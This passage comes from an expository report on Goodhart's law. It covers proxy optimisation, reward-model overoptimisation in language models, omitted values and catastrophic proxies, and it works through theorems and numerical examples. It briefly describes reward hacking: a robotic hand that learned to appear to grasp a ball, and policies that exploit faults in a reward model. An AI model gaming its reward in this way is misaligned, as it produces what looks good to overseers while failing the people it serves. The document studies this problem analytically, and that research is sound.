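For thick-tailed errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can become counterproductive once α falls below about ε = √(1/ρ² − 1). By this estimate, the agent should select no more strictly than about the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, or the top 14% at 0.99. To select the top 1% safely, it needs a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is only a rough guide because it ignores constant factors. In the example above, ε is 0.3, so the rule would stop the agent at the top 30%, where the average true value is 0.84. Continuing to the top 8% would have raised the average to 0.92. The rule is even more conservative when true values also follow a power law. In one such case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, ε is 1/256, but stricter selection only becomes harmful at about the top one in four million options. If true values have a thicker tail than the errors,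 the correlation among the selected options tends towards 1, because the most extreme scores then mostly belong to exceptional options.

With normal errors and normal true values, selection stays useful much longer. The correlation among the selected options remains substantial as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). This threshold is about 12% when the overall correlation is 0.9, and about one in 50 billion when it is 0.99. Below the threshold, the proxy predicts differences within the selected group poorly, but the group's average true value keeps rising. For true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an overall correlation of 0.9, that average is 1.58 for the top 10% by proxy, 2.40 for the top 1% and 3.03 for the top 0.1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart, because the correlation vanishes while the goal still increases.

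Log-normal errors are harder to analyse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations suggested that true value rises, falls and then rises again beyond its first peak, though they warn that the results may be unreliable. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that if true value is bounded and log-normal errors are independent of it, the expected true value eventually returns to the average of the whole pool, so any second rise would be temporary under these conditions.

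### Back to the average, but no lower

The last column of the table ends at 0.50, the average value of an option picked at random. It can't go lower when errors are independent of true value. A better option never needs a larger error than a worse one to pass a cut-off, so it is at least as likely to pass. The options that pass therefore have an average true value at least as high as the pool's.

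Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for a broad class of errors, the expected true value of options with U ≥ t tends to this lower limit, the unselected average, as t grows. Their theorem assumes that the errors are independent of true value and subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. It also assumes that true value has a sufficiently thinner tail than the errors. A companion theorem shows that if the errors are independent of true value but have tails thinner than any exponential, and true value has no upper bound, then expected true value grows without limit as t grows.

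A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that preceded the paper, objected to the word "catastrophic" because doing as badly as if nobody had optimised "isn't very bad; it's where we started from!" The reply was that the name alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill entirely while learning a new one, and that under independence the result can't be worse than if nobody had optimised.

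An agent with a proven procedure can lose considerably when true value falls back to the pool's average, because people seldom keep a procedure that does no better than choosing at random. Suppose the procedure yields 0.8 in the power-law example. Choosing from the top 10% by the proxy yields 0.12 more than the procedure, and choosing from the top 1% yields 0.05 more. Choosing from the top 0.1% yields 0.08 less, and the loss approaches 0.3 as selection becomes stricter, even though selecting by the proxy never yields less than the pool's average.

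### When the error depends on true value

True value can fall below the average if worse options tend to have larger errors. Suppose half the options in a pool are sound and worth 1, and half are flawed and worth 0. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but their standard deviation is 1 for sound options and 2 for flawed ones.

| Cut-off on the proxy | Share of the pool kept | Average true value |
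|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.06 |

A little selection helps because sound options score higher on average. But at a cut-off of 4, a sound option needs an error of three standard deviations to pass, while a flawed one needs only two. If an agent keeps the top 1.2% of options, almost all of them are flawed, even though the proxy's errors are unbiased and thin-tailed.

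Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on true value, strict enough selection picks options with whichever true value has the largest spread. If that value is low, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs of options correctly.

For an agent who scores n options and takes the highest, called best-of-n selection, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) has a formula for roughly when the decline begins. Let correct answers have scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong ones have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n normal scores is approximately the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting the two maxima equal and solving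 for n gives

n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

An agent can safely compare about 90 options when the gap between the means is 3 and the difference between the standard deviations is 1. Halving that difference raises the number to about 66 million, so an agent who cannot estimate the spreads accurately has little idea how many options it can safely compare.

Dependence between the errors and true value can also do much more damage than this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. The errors differ only in the thickness of their tail, which is thickest for the worst options. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors tend to go with low true values, true value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when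 the errors have a thinner tail. A thin tail is therefore reassuring only if the errors are independent of true value, or nearly so.

Kwa and colleagues also warn that strict selection can work less well when errors are smaller for the best options. If true values are normal with standard deviation 1 and independent normal errors have standard deviation 2, the true value of the selected options grows without limit as selection becomes stricter. They then remove the error from every option whose true value is outside the range −1 to 1. This makes the proxy more accurate, but true value no longer grows without limit, because nearly all the extreme scores now belong to mediocre options with large errors. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the mediocre options need smaller errors to reach extreme scores. This mistake doesn't affect the warning.

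Selecting on the proxy can still help when true value and error are dependent. If the two are jointly normal, expected true value is a linear function of the score, so stricter selection either always raises it or always lowers it. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that stricter selection always raises it if true value has a larger variance than error, however strongly the two are correlated.

People disagree about how often a real proxy's error is independent of true value. One critic of the blog post thought this assumption implausible for most applications, because a proxy usually fails by behaving differently in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more imitation humans than real ones. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as extremal failure, whereas the theorems about independent errors describe regressional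 failure. Kwa and colleagues agree that independence is a strong assumption, but they chose it to show that strict selection can fail even when the error is unrelated to true value.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how an ordinary modelling mistake can produce the more harmful kind of error. They tested 100,000 versions of a simple content recommendation algorithm, using a proxy that underestimated how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. The correlation between proxy and true value was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. The disappointment was about 60,000 and the regret about 55,600. They don't present this toy model as strong evidence about real recommender systems.

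### Over-optimising a reward model

Some of the most detailed measurements of what happens as selection becomes stricter come from language models. Developers who want a model to give answers that people like cannot ask people to judge every answer, so they collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy. Developers can use it for best-of-n selection, or use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

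In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They defined its score as the true value, which made true value easy to measure. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then used each proxy to select answers and recorded the gold scores of those answers.

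To measure how far selection had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the original probability of an answer x, and P(x) is its probability after selection or training, the divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

This is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new model often gives answers that the original would almost never have given. For best-of-n selection it follows directly from n. Suppose we rank all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers is

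KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.19 for the best of two answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The formula is exact if no two answers tie, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports it as an upper bound.

As selection became stricter, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score for best-of-n selection with

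R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was d × (a − b × log d). They had chosen the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000 accurately.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 150 answers. If a proven procedure has a gold score of 0.8, selecting by the proxy beats it only when n is between about 8 and 12,000. The gold score doesn't drop below that of the original model until n is about 24 million, so as n increases, the agent falls behind the procedure long before it does worse than random choice.

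Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, which declined less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar change in score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

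Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors the gold score would rise indefinitely. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well after extra length had stopped improving quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether thick tails were responsible. They had an openly available reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 texts written by another language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The results for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They concluded that dependence between error and true value was the more likely explanation, though they could not rule out that the reward models in the earlier experiment had thicker tails than the ones they tested.

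The main weakness of the gold-model design is that the "true value" was itself a model's score, so the experiment measures how selecting by one model affects the score of another. It leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, which can be large when an answer only appears good. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Reward models may also share some of their mistakes, in which case the gold model would give high scores to answers that a person would reject.

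### Why a limit on KL divergence may not help

The gold score fell at high KL divergence, which developers commonly penalise during reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are thick-tailed, the penalty can fail to protect true value. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model, but their true value is essentially no better than the original's.

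Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1, so the original model produces an answer with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion times. A new policy is the same except that it produces such an answer once in a thousand times. This raises the average proxy score by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.02, about a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. The other 99.9% of answers are neither better nor worse than before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would need a divergence of about 50,000.

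The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would usually find them. Best-of-n selection cannot produce them, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) confirms that, for a class of thick-tailed rewards that excludes power laws, the proxy score under best-of-n grows only as a power of log n. This slow growth limits how far the proxy score can outpace true value, but it doesn't guarantee that true value improves.

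### What later measurements found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 questions. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

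√(min{log M, K})

This formula explained 97–99% of the variation. It held across different model sizes, with noisy labels, and for both best-of-n selection and a method that gradually shifts probability towards high-scoring answers.

The square-root rise with KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues had observed at low divergence, therefore held up. The new finding is that the amount of data limits how high the gold score can go. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if gold scores are normal, the best of 2M answers is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. No method of using the comparisons can do better. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 25%.

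The formula levels off but never decreases, so it describes how much improvement the data can support, not how far the gold score may fall if selection continues. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the divergence limit in line with log M, because a higher limit risks over-optimising the proxy. They again use a model's score as the true value.

Gui and colleagues avoided that problem by using tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In one experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the problem and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline for any reward model on either set. When they were given only the answer, one reward model failed clearly on one set. The accuracy of the answers it ranked highest peaked when it chose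 from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256.

They also analysed public data with 32 answers per question, covering five tasks and answers from four language models. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is encouraging for moderate selection, but the best of 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5, and the best of 256 to 4.5, while the earlier experiments went up to 10. At n = 64, about half the chosen answers come from the top 1% by proxy score. A fault confined to the top 0.01% would hardly show in either data set, but it would dominate the results at n = 100,000.

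In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) claim that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. The claim is too strong within a range of selection that someone has tested. Gui and colleagues used one half of their data to estimate where the declines would occur, and capping n accordingly improved results in the other half, although ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good at identifying the tasks at risk. The claim is better supported outside the tested range, because Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can show that true value will keep rising at values of n larger than the set.

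## Values left out of the proxy

In the last two sections, proxies failed because their scores contained errors. A proxy that measures without error can still lead to a loss if it leaves out something of value that needs the same resources as the things it measures.

Suppose a library has 40 staff hours a week to divide between lending books and helping visitors. For years it has spent 4 hours on lending and 36 on help. Both have diminishing returns, with x hours of lending worth √x and y hours of help worth √y, so true value is V = √x + √y. The library can count its loans but has no measure of help, so it adopts the proxy U = √x and moves one hour from help to lending every month.

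| Hours of lending | Hours of help | Proxy U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.16 | 8.64 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.48 | 8.64 |
| 36 | 4 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 39 | 1 | 6.24 | 7.24 |
| 40 | 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

Moving the first hour from help to lending adds 0.24 to the value of lending and takes 0.08 from the value of help. Moving the last hour adds 0.08 and takes 1. True value therefore rises until help and lending get equal hours, falls back to its starting level at 36 hours of lending, and ends at 6.32.

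The loss against the old procedure is 1.68 and the regret is 2.62, but the disappointment is zero. The library no longer offers help, only lending, and the proxy is accurate for lending. While the library still offered some help, the proxy was always below true value, so a library that checked its forecasts for excessive optimism would find none.

The loss depends on how much the omitted good matters. If lending counted double, so that V = 2√x + √y, the old procedure would be worth 10 and maximising loans would yield 12.65. That is still short of the best split, 32 hours and 8, which is worth 14.14. It also depends on how far help can fall. In the original example, a rule that reserves at least 4 hours for help is enough to prevent any loss. (Economists study the same shift of effort as multitask incentives, where an employer rewards some tasks and not others.)

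### Why omitted goods fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, extend this to any number of goods. They had in mind designers who can write only part of what they want into an AI system's objective, but nothing in the mathematics is specific to AI. The model has five assumptions:

- True value is continuous, and it rises when any one good increases and the others stay the same.
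- Cost is also continuous and rises with every good. The agent can only reach states whose cost is within the budget.
- Each good has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every good it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The agent moves through affordable states until the proxy approaches its maximum, or grows without limit if it has none.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every good the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed budget to increase a good that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the agent would not have finished maximising.

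This need not be bad, as in the library example when lending counts double. The second theorem therefore gives the condition under which true value must fall below any chosen level v. For every v, the states that are within the agent's resources and worth at least v must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, an agent that goes far enough in any direction reaches a state that is beyond its resources or worth less than v. (This test ignores the floors.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every v, every incomplete proxy and every omitted good, a low enough floor for that good guarantees that maximising the proxy eventually brings true value down to v or lower.

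The proof uses the same exchange as before. Among the feasible states worth at least v, some state s has the highest proxy score, because the set is compact. If an omitted good is above its floor at s, the agent can cut it a little and raise an included one, which increases the proxy score. Every feasible state that scores higher than s is worth less than v, and an agent that keeps raising the proxy must eventually end up in one of those states.

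When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. It holds whenever value and cost are both sums over the individual goods, the marginal cost of each good stays above some positive level, and each good's marginal value per unit of cost never rises and tends to zero as the amount of that good increases. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a case where the condition fails. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Moving a unit of budget from x to y always adds 2 to true value and subtracts 1, so the allocation that maximises the proxy also maximises true value.

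Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a recommender system that affects four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, which is worth 18. Maximising only revenue plus engagement quality gives 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which is worth 14.14. Having 5 of each good would have been worth 20.

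The paper presents this as a case that meets the conditions of the second theorem, but as written it doesn't. A negative amount of well-being has a positive square, so it would use up budget rather than free it. True value stops falling at 14.14, however low the floors are.

### Comparing the result with the status quo

Neth's main objection is that the compactness condition is a poor guide to when proxies do harm. In one way it is too weak, because the theorem guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough. He gives an example that meets the condition, with two goods, happiness x and beauty y, where V = x + y, neither can fall below 0, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, so V is 4.25. This is a loss of 1.75 if it started with 3 of each good, but a gain of 0.25 if it started with 2 of each. Starting with 2 of each used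 only 8 of the 20 units of budget, so maximising happiness alone still raised V.

In another respect, the condition is too strong. It fails for every V with a lower limit, because all feasible states are then worth at least that limit, and without floors the set of feasible states is unbounded. But if V is x + y passed through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, the agent still ends in the same state, which is still worse than the starting state of 3 each.

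Neth proposes two replacements, which correspond to this report's regret and loss against the procedure:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, some omitted good is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then always leaves some regret.
- Actual Balance: in the status quo, some omitted good is above its floor, and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than the status quo. Maximising the proxy then ends in a loss.

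The library satisfies both, because without any help it can reach at most 6.32, less than the 8 it had. If lending counts double, only Minimal Balance holds. Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the first theorem already puts the omitted goods at their floors. But people can check Actual Balance without following the whole process. They only have to ask whether the best they could do with none of the omitted good would be better than what they have now. To answer, they need to rank states, not assign them exact numbers.

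Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already somewhat balanced and things are often the way they are for a reason. This reasoning is more convincing for a procedure with a good record than for just any status quo.

He also considers giving up some value to find out the true value function and maximising that instead. This beats maximising the proxy if the investigation uses up less value than the regret, which is 2.62 in the library example. An agent with a proven procedure should use a stricter test and investigate only if the result would also beat that procedure. If the investigation uses up 1, the library ends with 8.94 − 1 = 7.94, which is better than maximising loans but slightly worse than leaving the hours alone.

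### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, holding every omitted good at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, provided the proxy values the included goods correctly given those levels. In the library, where all 40 hours are in use, this would prevent the loss but also rule out any gain. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the agent must avoid disturbing goods that nobody has listed.

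Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a good's marginal value per unit of cost its sensitivity. If the proxy includes the goods with the highest sensitivity, and the agent doesn't waste resources, small increases in the proxy also increase true value. The library could count loans until lending reached 20 hours and then stop. With more goods, the designer can repeatedly choose the most and least sensitive ones and let the agent trade only between those two. If true value is concave and cost is convex, this leads to the best state.

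Neth replies that the method requires someone to measure every good and its sensitivity, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule of stopping when true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but that sense may come late. The library's true value peaks after 16 months, and if the staff take another 16 months to notice the decline, true value will be back at its starting level. The staff may also misread the cause, since true value can fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy.

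### Proxies that include every good

Neth also points out that the model covers only proxies that omit some goods entirely. A proxy can include every good and still be simpler than true value. For example, someone who doesn't know how much each good matters might add them up.

In the library, a proxy with the wrong weights can be fairly safe. Let U = w√x + √y, where the correct w is 1. Maximising U gives lending w² times as many hours as help. With w = 2, the split is 32 hours to 8, which is worth 8.49 at the correct weight and beats the old procedure. Overrating lending matches the old procedure at w = 3 and does worse only above that.

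A proxy with the wrong shape is more dangerous. The proxy U = 1.01x + y gives the two goods almost equal weight but leaves out diminishing returns. Each hour moved from help to lending raises it by 0.01, so the library moves all 40 hours to lending and ends with a true utility of 6.32, the same as if the proxy had left out help entirely.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call a proxy η-catastrophic if expected true value ends at η or lower as optimisation becomes arbitrarily strong. This must hold for every method of optimisation and for any starting probabilities that rule no state out. If η is the lowest true value in the world they are modelling, they call the proxy simply catastrophic. "Catastrophic" is a relative term here, because the worst available state may be quite mild.

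Assuming there is a limit to how far the goods can rise or fall, Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic proxy that increases with every good exists exactly when some efficient state is worth η or less. A state is efficient if no feasible state has more of one good without less of another. Any proxy that increases with every good has its maximum at an efficient state, since otherwise the agent could raise it further. Conversely, they construct an increasing function for any efficient state that is higher there than at every other feasible state.

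Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One efficient state has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some proxy that increases with both goods is highest in that state. The theorem also limits the loss. In the library, every way of using all 40 hours is efficient, and the worst of them is worth 6.32. Maximising a proxy that increases with both goods can therefore reduce true value to 6.32 but no lower, whereas leaving every hour unused would be worth 0. If every efficient state were better than the old procedure, maximising any such proxy would yield more than following the procedure.

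### One wrong score is enough

Cross and colleagues also consider a test defined on states of the world rather than on separate goods. There are finitely many states, each with a true value between 0, the worst imaginable, and 1, the best imaginable. Developers accept a proxy if it disagrees with true value on at most a fraction β of the states. If true value varies between states but no state has a value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test whenever β allows even one disagreement. The proof constructs a proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 and every other state its true value.

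In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Diverting a train delays it, and diverting both makes them crash.

| Switch settings | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but maximising it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a proxy that scores only one of them wrongly would pass even a test that allows one error in a million.

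If some states have a perfect true value of 1, the proxy must also score all of them below 1, or they would tie with the worst state. A catastrophic proxy then needs one more wrong score than there are perfect states, provided that true value takes at least three different levels. For example, if sending both trains straight on were worth 1 instead of 0.9, two of the four scores would have to be wrong.

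A similar result holds for continuous worlds, where the proxy can have a narrow spike at the worst point. However strict the test is, a proxy with a thin enough spike will pass it. Cross and colleagues concede that this proxy is unnatural, and that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, without estimating how likely training is to produce one. An estimate would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model doesn't have.

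Suppose one of the four railway states, picked at random, gets a random score between 0 and 1 in place of its true value. The agent then causes the crash only if the crash is the mis-scored state and scores above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. On average the agent gets 0.825, compared with 0.5 from setting the switches at random and 0.9 from always sending both trains straight on.

Random scoring mistakes have a different effect in a large world. Imagine a million states, none worth more than 0.9, of which 1% have random scores. About 1,000 of those scores exceed 0.9, so the state with the highest score is almost certainly mis-scored. It could be any of the mis-scored states, so its expected true value is the average across all states, as with the independent thick-tailed errors in the previous section. Whether that is a disaster depends on how bad the average state is.

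### Maximising a proxy compared with uninformed behaviour

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the average can be very bad, and that an agent would often do better if it knew nothing. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns which outcomes each policy leads to and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. True value depends only on the outcome and lies between −1 and 1.

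Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. Contemporary value is the most a policy can yield on average when chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Primordial value is the most an agent can yield by fully understanding the environment and maximising a reward function that contains no information about the designer's preferences. They expect primordial value to be near zero and contemporary value to be much higher. They place a safety threshold t between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

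Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about true value that the proxy must carry if the agent is to reach t. In bits, this minimum is

(1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here b is primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value obtained that way, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. If t is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the expression in square brackets equals 2.33 bits.

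A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the agent will be able to reach one outcome in a thousand, but the designer doesn't know which ones. We can sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be reachable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. If the proxy contains no information about which outcomes are safe, that outcome has a 1% chance of being safe. Raising this chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and the designer must do it for all 1,000 groups, so the proxy needs at least 2,330 bits.

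The value of a mostly determines whether the requirement is prohibitive. The minimum is about 290 kilobytes if a is one in a million, which is easy to supply, but about 290 gigabytes if a is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues discuss a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. They suggest that describing one outcome, a full record of future data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a plan covering all contingencies would need millions or billions of outcomes.

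This probably overstates the first factor, because the square bracket counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe a particular one. For the bracket to reach a terabyte with t at 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. A second version allows clusters of outcomes with the same true value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, assuming that all outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable in any given environment. If they are not, the minimum information required can fall a long way. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being reachable. At least one outcome in a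 given cluster is then reachable 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2,330 bits to less than 4. This removes the reason to think that the task is impossible, although it doesn't prove that so little information would be enough.

### Is uninformed behaviour safe?

Contemporary value does not appear in the formula, but it matters because Marklund and colleagues require the threshold t to be no higher than contemporary value. An agent that falls short of t has therefore done worse than an uninformed policy could have. They assume there is room for such a threshold. In the simplified case, they give each policy a probability of being safe and require it to exceed the probability that a random outcome is safe. If these probabilities are 90% and 1%, for example, uninformed behaviour is far better than maximising an uninformed reward function, but only because we chose those numbers.

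Marklund and colleagues support the assumption with examples. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there. A coding agent that acts at random will hardly ever get a change to the grid's software accepted. Both examples are convincing, but these agents are safe because of their surroundings. The robot is on a floor where falling does little harm, and engineers are running the grid and reviewing the changes. Marklund and colleagues equate the grid's contemporary value with current human practice. So the alternative that beats maximising the proxy is a proven procedure that an incompetent agent cannot disturb.

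If the agent controlled the grid's switches directly, random actions could easily black out a city. In chess, random moves lose to almost any competent opponent, and maximising a crude proxy, such as the value of the pieces on the board, works much better.

The formal definition allows for more than these examples suggest, because contemporary value is what the best fixed policy achieves, and that policy need not act at random. A driver who knows nothing about the road ahead can still decide to brake. The assumption is therefore most plausible where stopping or doing nothing is safe, and least plausible where someone has to keep acting well, such as when landing an aeroplane.

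### Goldilocks' Law

Even under these assumptions, a proxy that leads to catastrophe when the agent maximises it fully can be useful when the agent is less capable. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best without any information. It then multiplies the probability of each policy by

exp(λ × U)

and rescales the results so that they sum to one. U is now the policy's expected proxy score in the real environment, and λ is the strength of optimisation. When λ is zero the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it comes close to choosing the highest-scoring policy every time.

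Suppose the starting policies are almost evenly divided between good ones, with V = 1 and U = 1, and mediocre ones, with V = 0.6 and U = 0. One policy in a thousand exploits a fault in the proxy and has V = 0 and U = 3.

| λ | Chance of a policy that exploits the fault | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.55 |
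| 4 | 85% | 0.14 |

At first the agent mainly replaces mediocre policies with good ones, but later it replaces good policies with ones that exploit the fault. Once λ reaches about 2.4, it does worse than if it had ignored the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit yields more than contemporary value at some positive λ. The only other condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. As λ rises from zero, expected true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between U and V among the starting policies, averaged over the possible environments and preferences. They build a proxy for which this average is positive by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of true value.

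By the same calculation, a proxy needs to rank ordinary policies better than chance to help, but it can be badly wrong about rare ones as long as optimisation stays weak. If the covariance is negative, even slight optimisation makes things worse. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or the point where it ends. In the example, both depend on how common the faulty policies are, which a designer may not know. Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting optimisation, and suggest quantilisers, agents that choose at random from a top fraction of their options.

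## Simplified models and limited search

In the last three sections, the agent went wrong because it scored its options badly. An agent can also value outcomes correctly but predict them with a model that is much simpler than the world. Its choices are then sometimes worse and sometimes better than they would be with a more detailed model.

### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage set out the version of expected utility theory in which probabilities are the agent's own judgements. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) lists its four parts: possible states of the world, consequences, acts (which assign a consequence to each state), and the agent's preferences over acts.

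A complete state would settle everything the agent cares about, but nobody can list such states. People instead work with a short list that ignores most distinctions, which Savage called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how he explained the idea with two proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, yet modern Bayesians proceed as though it always applied.

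Suppose a stallholder must order either sun hats or T-shirts for a covered market. Hats bring in 10 on a sunny day and nothing on a wet one, while T-shirts bring in 4 in any weather. Half of all days are sunny, but the market opens on half of all days, and most of those are wet.

| Market | Weather | Probability | Hats | T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Sunny | 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| Open | Wet | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
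| Closed | Sunny | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | Wet | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

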